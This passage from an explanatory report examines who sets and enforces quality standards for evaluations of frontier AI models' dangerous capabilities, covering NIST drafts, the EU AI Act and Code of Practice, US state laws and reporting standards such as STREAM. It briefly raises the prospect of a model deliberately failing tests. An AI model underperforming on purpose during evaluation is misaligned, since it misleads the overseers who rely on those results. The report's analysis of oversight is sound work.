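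This protection makes the result less precise. If the model answers 10 of the 25 final questions correctly, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 23% to 59%. With 40 correct out of 100, it would run from about 31% to 50%. For someone comparing commercial chatbots, the narrower interval may not be worth the risk of an inflated score. Someone trying to rule out a dangerous capability has more reason to worry about a score that is too low, and might keep more questions for the final test. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, so evaluators may do this, but reviewers can't treat a departure from those percentages as a fault.

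The members also disagree about, or haven't decided, more basic matters. In February 2026 they published eight areas of consensus, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance and report their uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the open questions alongside these. One is whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation can hardly begin without one, but the question arose because the Network also deals with ordinary benchmarks, which often don't measure risk at all. By July, institutes from Singapore, Canada and France had each published an answer to one of the February questions, but none addressed this one.

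### The American drafts

The Network's July document builds on AI 800-2, a draft by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described its practices as voluntary. The practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the Network's document still linked to the initial public draft.

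Outsiders can at least try to change such a draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's three-stage structure and includes the researchers' own findings on how reliably AI agents perform. Of the three bodies, NIST comes closest to an open process in this respect, but the process becomes accountable only if NIST also explains which comments it accepted and why it rejected the others.

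The US government also doesn't claim to be neutral. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the preliminary international consensus reflects many of its AI centre's efforts. It adds that the centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and wants practices that reflect American values. All governments pursue their interests in standards bodies, and advice to separate tuning questions from final questions has little to do with national interest. National interest could matter much more if the Network discussed which capabilities are dangerous or how much evidence is enough.

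Another NIST document, AI 800-1, is closer to the subject of dangerous capabilities because it covers managing the risk that people deliberately misuse AI models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists it as a second public draft, with comments due by March 2025. AI 800-3, a report on statistics, presents a method that NIST says often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It illustrates the method with data from 22 models on three benchmarks. Evaluators could start using the method now, but the report doesn't require them to.

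NIST also runs tests. It announced a voluntary programme that would start in the summer of 2026 and test models on data their developers hadn't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version would have few datasets and tasks.

In November 2026 NIST took up one of the areas the Network had left out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.) This is the most relevant step so far for developers' biological thresholds, but it is still a draft of best practices.

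The centre responsible for this work is small and unsettled. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

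Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it attention and money. Both could happen. The arrangement is a particular problem for a standard-setter because outsiders can no longer tell whether a change to a draft came from the public comments or from the White House.

The White House has also written a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, which it finalised in August 2026. It had not released the text when CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The framework can't serve as a shared standard while the public can't read it, because outsiders can't check whether an evaluation meets it. It may still be good, and companies may well follow it.

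Abdu and Jacobs are right that the process is missing, but the bodies are mostly open about this. NIST calls its practices voluntary and labels its drafts as drafts, and the Network calls its document best practice. The problem of borrowed authority would arise later, if a developer announced that it had followed international best practice and readers took this to mean that its model was safe. The Network's document could not support that inference because it does not cover how to interpret results.

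### What 121 experts agreed on

Researchers have also tried to measure agreement directly. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same survey questions in several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the others' answers between rounds. In one such study in 2026, 121 participants from four groups considered 32 candidate practices for AI evaluations. After two rounds, they had agreed on 27, according to the study's summary.

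That is more agreement than one might expect from the disputes between evaluators, but its significance depends on the definition of consensus. If the four groups were equal in size, a practice that needed support from 75% of all participants could pass even if one entire group opposed it, whereas requiring 75% within each group would let that group block it. The difference matters when one group would have to follow the practice and another would rely on the results.

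The groups did disagree about externally verifiable checks before a run, which are harder to agree on than a requirement that evaluators describe their methods. A developer might, for example, deposit its pass mark and elicitation plan with an outside body before testing starts, so that others could later confirm that it hadn't changed the mark. This is one of the few practices that would directly limit a developer's ability to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results.

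One legitimate reason to oppose such checks is that registration takes time. Another is that a rigid plan would force evaluators to continue a test even after they had found the kind of design flaw that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. But a check can allow changes as long as the evaluator records them with a date and a reason. Readers can then judge the reason for themselves, as they can with the late change to a success threshold in the trial with 153 novices. A detailed plan could also reveal sensitive information about a threat, but the outside body can keep such a plan confidential.

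Other documents also don't require these checks. The Network's document describes preregistration (agreeing on the research approach before collecting data) as best practice in its glossary, but doesn't list it among its steps for evaluators. Reuel and colleagues left commitments made before a run out of their reporting format and assigned them to separate registration systems, because they feared that evaluators wouldn't adopt a format that asked for information that can't be found in published material. That is sensible for a voluntary format, but it means evaluators are least likely to record the commitments that would be most useful to a suspicious outsider.

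A Delphi study can't turn its 27 practices into standards, because its participants speak only for themselves, they don't have to answer the public's objections, and no developer has to accept the outcome. It could still give a standards body a good first draft and a list of the arguments the body would have to settle.

### Who could settle them

One proposal is for the EU to create a taskforce on evaluation standards within the bodies that its AI Act set up. At the time of the proposal, the EU was the only jurisdiction that required evaluations of general-purpose models, and no standards existed for the quality of those evaluations. The taskforce would promote validity and reproducibility and keep up with changing risks. Unlike the three bodies, it would be backed by law. It would also be close to the regulator that had to use its work, which might make its standards practical. Whether the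 public should trust those standards would depend partly on who sat on the taskforce, and whether companies could fill most of the seats because they employ most of the experts.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues instead that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, is the right place to form a scientific consensus and communicate it to the public because of its reputation and drawing power. A conference could help with questions such as whether training a model on a task reliably prevents it from failing on purpose. It is less suited to deciding how much help a model may give a novice. AI researchers can agree on a model's success rate without deciding what rate society should accept, just as climate scientists can agree on how fast the planet is warming without setting a limit on emissions. Many AI experts also work for the developers, and few know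 much about viruses. Letting them decide what is acceptable would be the shift in authority that Abdu and Jacobs warn about.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. According to the paper, claims about the safety of AI systems still rely entirely on "company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This is a fair description of much of the field, though it overlooks the tests that government institutes run. Independent funding would weaken an evaluator's incentive to please the developer that hired it. Accreditation would be harder to start, because the clearinghouse would first need a standard for judging evaluators.

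These proposals would work better if each handled a different part of the job. Researchers could establish which methods work, a public body could turn them into requirements after hearing objections, and a clearinghouse could check that evaluators were competent to apply them. Splitting the work this way wouldn't end the regress, but different people could catch each other's mistakes, and no developer would write, apply and interpret the same rule.

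More bodies writing standards could also make things worse. Abdu and Jacobs note that voluntary standards risk becoming ineffective when too many compete and nobody agrees on which to adopt. Evaluators have already written AEF-1 for their own work, and STREAM is a proposed standard for what developers should report. If a developer can choose among a dozen respectable standards, it will easily find one it can meet.

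### The danger of fixing standards too early

Many researchers would object that evaluation methods are too immature for shared standards. A standard written now might preserve weak methods long after better ones exist. If a standards body had decided in early 2025 that a high score on a biology exam proves a model greatly helps novices in the laboratory, the trial with 153 participants would soon have cast doubt on that decision. By then companies would have built their procedures around the exam, and some would have resisted a change. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it stopped specifying its tests in advance.

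This is a strong argument against writing particular exams and scores into a standard, but a much weaker one against requirements on how evaluators support their conclusions. Evaluators should specify the attacker they are considering, keep tuning questions separate from final ones, and state how large an effect their study could have missed. None of these rules becomes obsolete when a stronger model appears. A standards body could also give every requirement an expiry date, so that keeping an old method would require a new decision.

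Waiting to set shared standards can also preserve weak methods. Without a shared requirement, a developer can keep running studies that are too small indefinitely, without anyone having to defend the practice in public. Developers are making consequential decisions with today's methods whether or not a standards body approves of them.

A more serious version of the worry is that standards bodies will start with whatever is easiest to standardise. The Network warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards abilities a machine can score and away from the ones they care about. The same pressure affects the Network's own work. Its first document covers automated tests, which are cheap to run and uniform, and leaves agents and uplift studies for later. Members plan to turn to agents next, and NIST has begun work on uplift. For now, the evaluations with the most guidance are among the least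 informative about whether someone could carry out an attack.

A standards body could reduce this danger by stating which conclusions a test can support. It might say, for instance, that automated tests alone, however well run, never justify concluding that a model couldn't help someone build a biological weapon. A developer could then follow every rule on automated testing and still have to admit that it hadn't shown its model to be safe. None of the three bodies has issued such a rule.

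Lawmakers and courts can give voluntary documents legal force by referring to them. They can also write broad requirements and leave others to supply the details. The Network notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Once such requirements have legal consequences, a regulator has to decide how a particular test can meet them.

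## What the law requires and who decides whether it is met

In the European Union, a public authority can find that a developer tested its model badly and fine the developer. The main American state laws give authorities a narrower power to act when a developer breaks its own published rules or misleads the public. A developer with weak rules can therefore follow them and still test badly.

### The European duty to evaluate

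The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could harm people across the Union. Providers' main duty, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It has applied since 2 August 2025.

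No standardised protocols exist yet for most dangerous-capability evaluations, and the Act allows for their absence. European standards bodies can write harmonised standards, and the Act presumes that a developer that meets them complies. Until those standards exist, a developer can rely on a code of practice. Under *Article 55*, a developer that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the European Commission, the EU's executive, to assess.

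*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet the duty. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts appointed by the Commission, and they call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could in principle fault a developer that had done everything in it.

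The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which its glossary calls "the quality standard for model evaluations". That standard has three parts, and the Code adds a separate requirement on elicitation.

| Requirement | What it means | Examples of how a developer can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting | Large enough samples, checks of statistical power, repeated runs |
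| External validity | The result is a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from the real world |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Independent repetition, or giving the regulator the code and data |
| Elicitation | Testers do at least as well as the relevant attackers could, using state-of-the-art methods | More computing time, better tools, further training |

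An evaluation can fail any of these requirements, which makes them more demanding than the voluntary guidance in the previous section. The invented developer's uplift study would probably fail the first, because it had too few volunteers. But the last column gives only examples, so the developer could reply that nobody had told it how many volunteers were enough. An official would then have to judge whether the study was free of serious flaws.

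Under the Code, evaluators also need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give the non-profit evaluator SecureBio five business days with Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. Four days looks inadequate under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, but SecureBio had narrowed its assessment to fit the time, and 20 days is a guide rather than a minimum. Researchers have since proposed more precise levels of access that would define words like "adequate".

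The Code is much less strict about how much risk is acceptable. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks it accepts. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be above what the model has reached, and the company must leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. An official could reasonably ask Anthropic how to measure whether a model can "significantly help" a novice. But if a company set a measurable tier far too high, the official would have to argue that the company had failed to justify it, because the Code gives no figure of its own.

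### Whether outside evaluators are compulsory

Published accounts disagree on whether developers must use outside evaluators. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that the AI Act recommends them but doesn't require them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) wrote that under the Code, signatories "must ensure" that qualified independent evaluators assess their models, with exceptions.

NPR is right that the Act doesn't require outside evaluators. Article 55 doesn't mention them, and a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute is right about the Code, whose signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff, unless an exception applies. A company that hasn't signed can do without outside evaluators if it persuades the Commission that its own approach is adequate.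 Even for a signatory, the legal offence would be breaking the Act, and the broken commitment would be evidence of that.

The first exception covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier "safe reference model". The developer must not foresee any materially different route to harm, must find that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and must not know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. This suits a smaller version of a model that has gone through the full process. It should rarely excuse a new flagship model, which its developer usually advertises as more capable than the last. But a model released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In that case, outsiders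 may never have tested either model.

The second exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Such a failure is plausible because only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, according to what the head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR. A developer could also cause this failure by offering terms that good evaluators refuse. It would have to show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that relying on the exception was justified, and the AI Office could ask what terms it had offered.

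### What the Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office said beforehand that it would still begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and might use its formal powers where these were not enough.

By the time a model goes on sale, signatories normally give the AI Office a report that is unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The report contains all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explains how the developer scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can ask for more samples.

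Some bad evaluations would be obvious from the report, such as one that rules out a dangerous capability after only ten failed runs. But if a developer reported 300 failed runs, all with mediocre tools, an official might have to test the model with better tools to show what was wrong.

The AI Office can do such testing under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It may evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information the office has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.

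Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the company can't watch what the testers try. This is far more than METR received for Mythos 5. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

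If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Hogan Lovells' *Supervision and enforcement* (2024). The developer first gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model's release before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

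These powers have an odd gap. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the duty to evaluate is in Article 55. On that wording, the Commission can't use that clause to make a developer redo a weak evaluation. It can request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it can have a model restricted or withdrawn. A fine, or the threat of one, may still persuade a developer to repeat the test.

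The EU therefore has a legal way to end the regress, though not a scientific one. North and South, the two invented laboratories, could argue indefinitely about whose test was competent. If North were a developer under the AI Act, the Commission could decide against it and a court could uphold the decision. That would settle the dispute legally, even if the Commission and the court were both wrong about the model.

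### Tests the Commission has bought

The Commission needs its own tests and people to judge developers' evaluations. SecureBio (2026) announced on 3 February that a consortium it belongs to had won a contract to help the AI Office monitor whether AI gives people access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The research group FAR.AI leads the consortium, which also includes GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp and SaferAI, whose researchers graded the companies' safety frameworks.

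Over three years, SecureBio is to adapt existing tests, write new ones for threats they miss, measure how human experts perform, and build systems for running everything consistently. The new tests may matter most, because Mythos 5 already beats the experts' average on virology questions like those in one of the existing tests, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Such a test can no longer reassure officials about the best models.

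The contract makes the Commission less dependent on developers' own results, but SecureBio also tests models for OpenAI before release, so the Commission's source of expertise isn't wholly separate. If SecureBio's tests missed a danger, OpenAI and the Commission might both miss it. The Commission's rule about recent contracts addresses this problem for experts it appoints to evaluate a particular model, but writing tests for the AI Office is a different role. The field is so small that excluding everyone who has worked with a developer might leave nobody competent to write the tests.

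### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, and takes account of national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. A company could cite NIST's voluntary drafts in its framework, but the law doesn't require it to meet them.

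When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It could lawfully report that none did. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The law gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose two companies each run an uplift study with 60 volunteers. The first had promised in its framework to use at least 200, so it has broken the law. The second had promised only "appropriate testing", so the attorney general would struggle to show a violation, even though its evaluation is no better and its framework is worse. Anthropic had stopped specifying its tests in advance even before SB 53 existed.

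The law gives no California official the power to find that a company followed its framework and still tested its model inadequately. It does require companies to publish their frameworks, so customers, journalists and legislators can criticise a vague one. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which discourages quiet changes. Legislators may also have been right to doubt that anyone could write a good technical standard in 2025.

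New York came closer to an outside standard. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found a company liable under that rule even if the company had kept all its promises. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The office could become good at recognising weak evaluations, but it will mainly hold companies to what they have published.

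The prohibition relied on the word "unreasonable", which is even less definite than "state of the art". A company would have learned what the word meant only when a court ruled, perhaps after the harm had occurred.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Their value depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would pass the company that promised "appropriate testing" and used 60 volunteers. An auditor who can also ask whether the testing supports the company's conclusions might not pass it, but would need a quality standard to justify the criticism. The shared standards are still mostly voluntary guidance, though there is some time to write them before the audits begin.

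Two California bills deal with who the auditors would be. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify that AI models meet their standards, and would give certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405, from the same year, would require auditors to register with a state agency that also collects complaints about their conduct. Registration would help the public identify bad auditors, but it wouldn't specify what auditors should look for. SB 813 comes closer to setting a quality standard, though it leaves private certifiers to write it. If developers can choose their certifier, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one, whose certificate would still help the developer in court.

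In October 2026, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. In one example, New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. The Center also warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Letting companies use a weak certificate as a legal defence would have this effect.

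### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the leaders of major AI companies and presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

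The accord is voluntary, so no authority can penalise a company for breaking it or for hiring a lenient auditor. It was also a sign that no federal regulation would follow for now. It could still do some good, because a company that had publicly promised an outside audit would be embarrassed not to have one.

Whether an evaluator counts as independent depends on the definition used. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. Anthropic could call Accenture independent in the ordinary sense of being a separate firm. The EU's Code requires that the evaluator not depend financially on the developer, and a firm as large as Accenture might meet that condition. If the Commission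 were choosing an expert to evaluate Claude, it would have to consider the business arrangement and would probably choose somebody else.

### "State of the art" as a legal criterion

Of all these laws, the AI Act sets the most direct standard for the quality of an evaluation, and its criterion is the state of the art. The advantage is that the standard improves with the science. If the Act had named a particular biology exam in 2024, developers could still satisfy it with that exam today. An evaluation that was good enough at release may also become inadequate later, because the Code requires a developer to update its report when better evaluation methods give it reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined.

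The companies being regulated may largely decide what the state of the art is, because they run most of the evaluations and employ many of the experts. The Code's glossary partly confirms this worry by defining "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the best methods at the time (Samwald et al.).

However, they define "state of the art" differently, as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Companies can't lower that standard just by agreeing among themselves to do less. An official could cite published work by outsiders, such as the 33 requirements for randomised trials, and argue that a developer had ignored methods anyone could have used.

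American courts have faced a similar problem. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing radio forecasts that would have warned them. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The Commission could take the same view of AI developers. But Hand knew that suitable radios existed and worked. An official who thinks a developer's elicitation was weak may not be able to name a better method, and the companies may not have published the best ones.

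Researchers also have no settled way to declare what the forefront is. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* found no genuine mechanism for forming scientific consensus on AI policy. Without one, both sides in a dispute over whether a method was state of the art could produce respected experts, and the Commission would have to choose between them.

Even a clear answer might not be enough, because a developer could meet the state of the art and still not know whether its model was dangerous. METR's careful measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was inconclusive. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who was one of the Code's vice-chairs, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

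The Code treats the test and the decision separately. A developer that signs it has to evaluate its model well and also justify, with a safety margin, why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the best methods leave great uncertainty, the margin should be wider, and sometimes the developer won't be able to justify release. The developer makes that judgement first, using criteria it wrote itself. The Commission can reject the justification, but it usually receives the full report only when the model goes on sale, and it can allow the developer to submit the report up to 15 business days later.

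## What developers tell the public

The European Commission can demand a developer's test data. Everyone else has to rely on what the developer publishes, mainly in the model report. A report can disclose an evaluation's result, the method that produced it, and the reasoning from the result to the determination. Readers who get only the result may draw the wrong conclusion even if the result is accurate. The table shows three versions of an invented entry, each adding to the one before.

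| What the developer discloses | The entry | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "Laboratory troubleshooting: 38%, below our pass mark" | The model is bad at troubleshooting |
| Result and method | Adds that the model got 19 of 50 questions right and 7 wrong and refused 24, that refusals counted as wrong, and that virologists averaged 45% | The model may be better than virologists, since it got 73% of the questions it attempted right |
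| Result, method and reasoning | Adds that the pass mark was 80%, because only a model that reliable could replace a human tutor, and that the developer chose it after the test | The verdict depends on a demanding mark, which the developer may have chosen to suit the result |

Nobody knows how the model would have done on the 24 questions it refused. The right score is somewhere between 38%, if it would have got them all wrong, and 86%, if it would have got them all right. The higher figure is above even the developer's demanding mark. The first version of the entry doesn't indicate this uncertainty.

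*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their evaluation results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines eight release documents from four companies, argues that even a candid and detailed report gives readers little more than a summary of the company's judgement if they can't follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety.

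### STREAM, a standard for reports

Researchers from GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford, together with an independent researcher, proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, which has 28 criteria in six groups (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). This first version is limited to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, so it doesn't fully cover uplift studies or probing by experts.

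| Group | Criteria | What a developer should disclose, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and harm in question, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, how the answer key was checked, who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the prompts and tools |
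| Model performance | 3 | Average scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How the results support the conclusion, what would have changed it, who disagreed |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so a single test rarely has to meet all 28. A reviewer gives one point for each criterion the report satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest. For the criterion on ruling a capability in or out, for example, a developer gets half a point for stating whether a score would be strong evidence either way. For the full point, it must also give the score ranges, justify them briefly, and disclose whether it set them before or after the test.

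The information has to be in the report itself, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. A developer may leave out sensitive details without penalty if it gives them to an independent party that vouches for them in the report.

STREAM measures how well a developer describes its test, not how good the test is. A high score means only that readers have the information they need to find the test's faults. The third version of the invented entry could earn the full point for its pass mark because the developer stated the mark, explained it, and admitted choosing it afterwards, even though that is a bad way to choose one. McCaslin and colleagues accept this limit and warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

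STREAM's criteria are also partly a compromise. Its drafters consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria that experts flagged as sensitive. They also tried not to demand much more work than a rigorous evaluation already takes. These choices make companies more likely to adopt STREAM, but they also gave companies some influence over what outsiders can expect them to disclose.

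### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to compare OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time. For most tests, two of them judged every criterion separately, then all three discussed the judgements and settled disagreements. They invited the companies to object before finalising the results.

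| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Troubleshooting published laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long questions about biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | The best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

A developer that had copied whichever company did best on each criterion would have fully satisfied 8 of the 23 criteria, by the researchers' overall count, and partly satisfied another 8. So the companies could have improved a good deal by learning from each other. SaferAI's graders found the same when they compared safety frameworks.

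No report satisfied any of the other seven criteria, even partly. None included a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether any plausible result would have changed the company's verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together rather than commit to a fixed rule, but they suggest it could still publish, in advance, a set of results that would indicate a higher risk than it expects.

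Missing details can change how a result looks. On SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report named the format but didn't explain how it might affect the comparison. However, SecureBio published its recommended format only after that report came out.

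Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it was better than its predecessors, but not that it outperformed human experts on three of the tests and may have matched them on the others. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack. Anthropic could have published one question with the dangerous parts blacked out.

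The comparison has weaknesses. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they admit that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. The companies also wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so a low score doesn't mean a company ignored it. Because the researchers chose unusually detailed reports, reports from the industry as a whole would probably score lower.

### What has changed since

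Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for 2026 reports. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift studies and outside review. Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four companies an F.

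These grades cover how well companies tested their models as well as how well they described the tests, while STREAM covers only the descriptions. The experts also chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company that wanted to improve its reports would learn more from a list of the criteria it had failed.

In its more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI uses SecureBio's harder format for the virology test. It states that the test has 322 questions, that 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and that the pass mark is 31%, roughly what the best fifth of experts achieve. Astra scored 55.78%. Anthropic's pass mark for what appears to be the same test is the experts' average, so a model that scored 25% would reach Anthropic's mark but miss OpenAI's. Readers can see this difference only because both companies published their marks.

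OpenAI also discloses how it treats refusals. On a test of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals and evasive answers count as successes. The pass mark is 80%, so Astra reaches it only if they are counted that way. OpenAI publishes both scores and uses the higher one, which is the cautious choice.

With refusals counted this way, Astra reached the marks on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as "High" as a precaution. But OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be useful. It doesn't explain how many marks a model would have to miss for the verdict to change, only that laboratory uplift studies might change it. This is more than the 2025 reports offered on what could change a verdict, but a reader still couldn't predict OpenAI's verdict on the next model from its scores.

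### Who did the testing, and whether results agree

STREAM covers the test itself but includes little about the circumstances in which it was run. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap with a template for any formal evaluation of a model, whether by the developer or an outsider. It covers the evaluators' expertise and background, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators using it should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

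The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources. They averaged 0.15 on how evaluators were chosen and paid, because 17 of the 20 disclosed nothing about this. Scores also varied within one company, with Google DeepMind's four documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 across all items.

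This kind of context can change how much weight a result deserves. In its account of SecureBio's tests of Astra, OpenAI gives the scores but doesn't mention that SecureBio had four days. An audit card would have a place for this detail. As with STREAM, though, a good score requires only disclosure. For example, an evaluator who discloses that nobody reviewed the work, and justifies this, gets full marks for that item.

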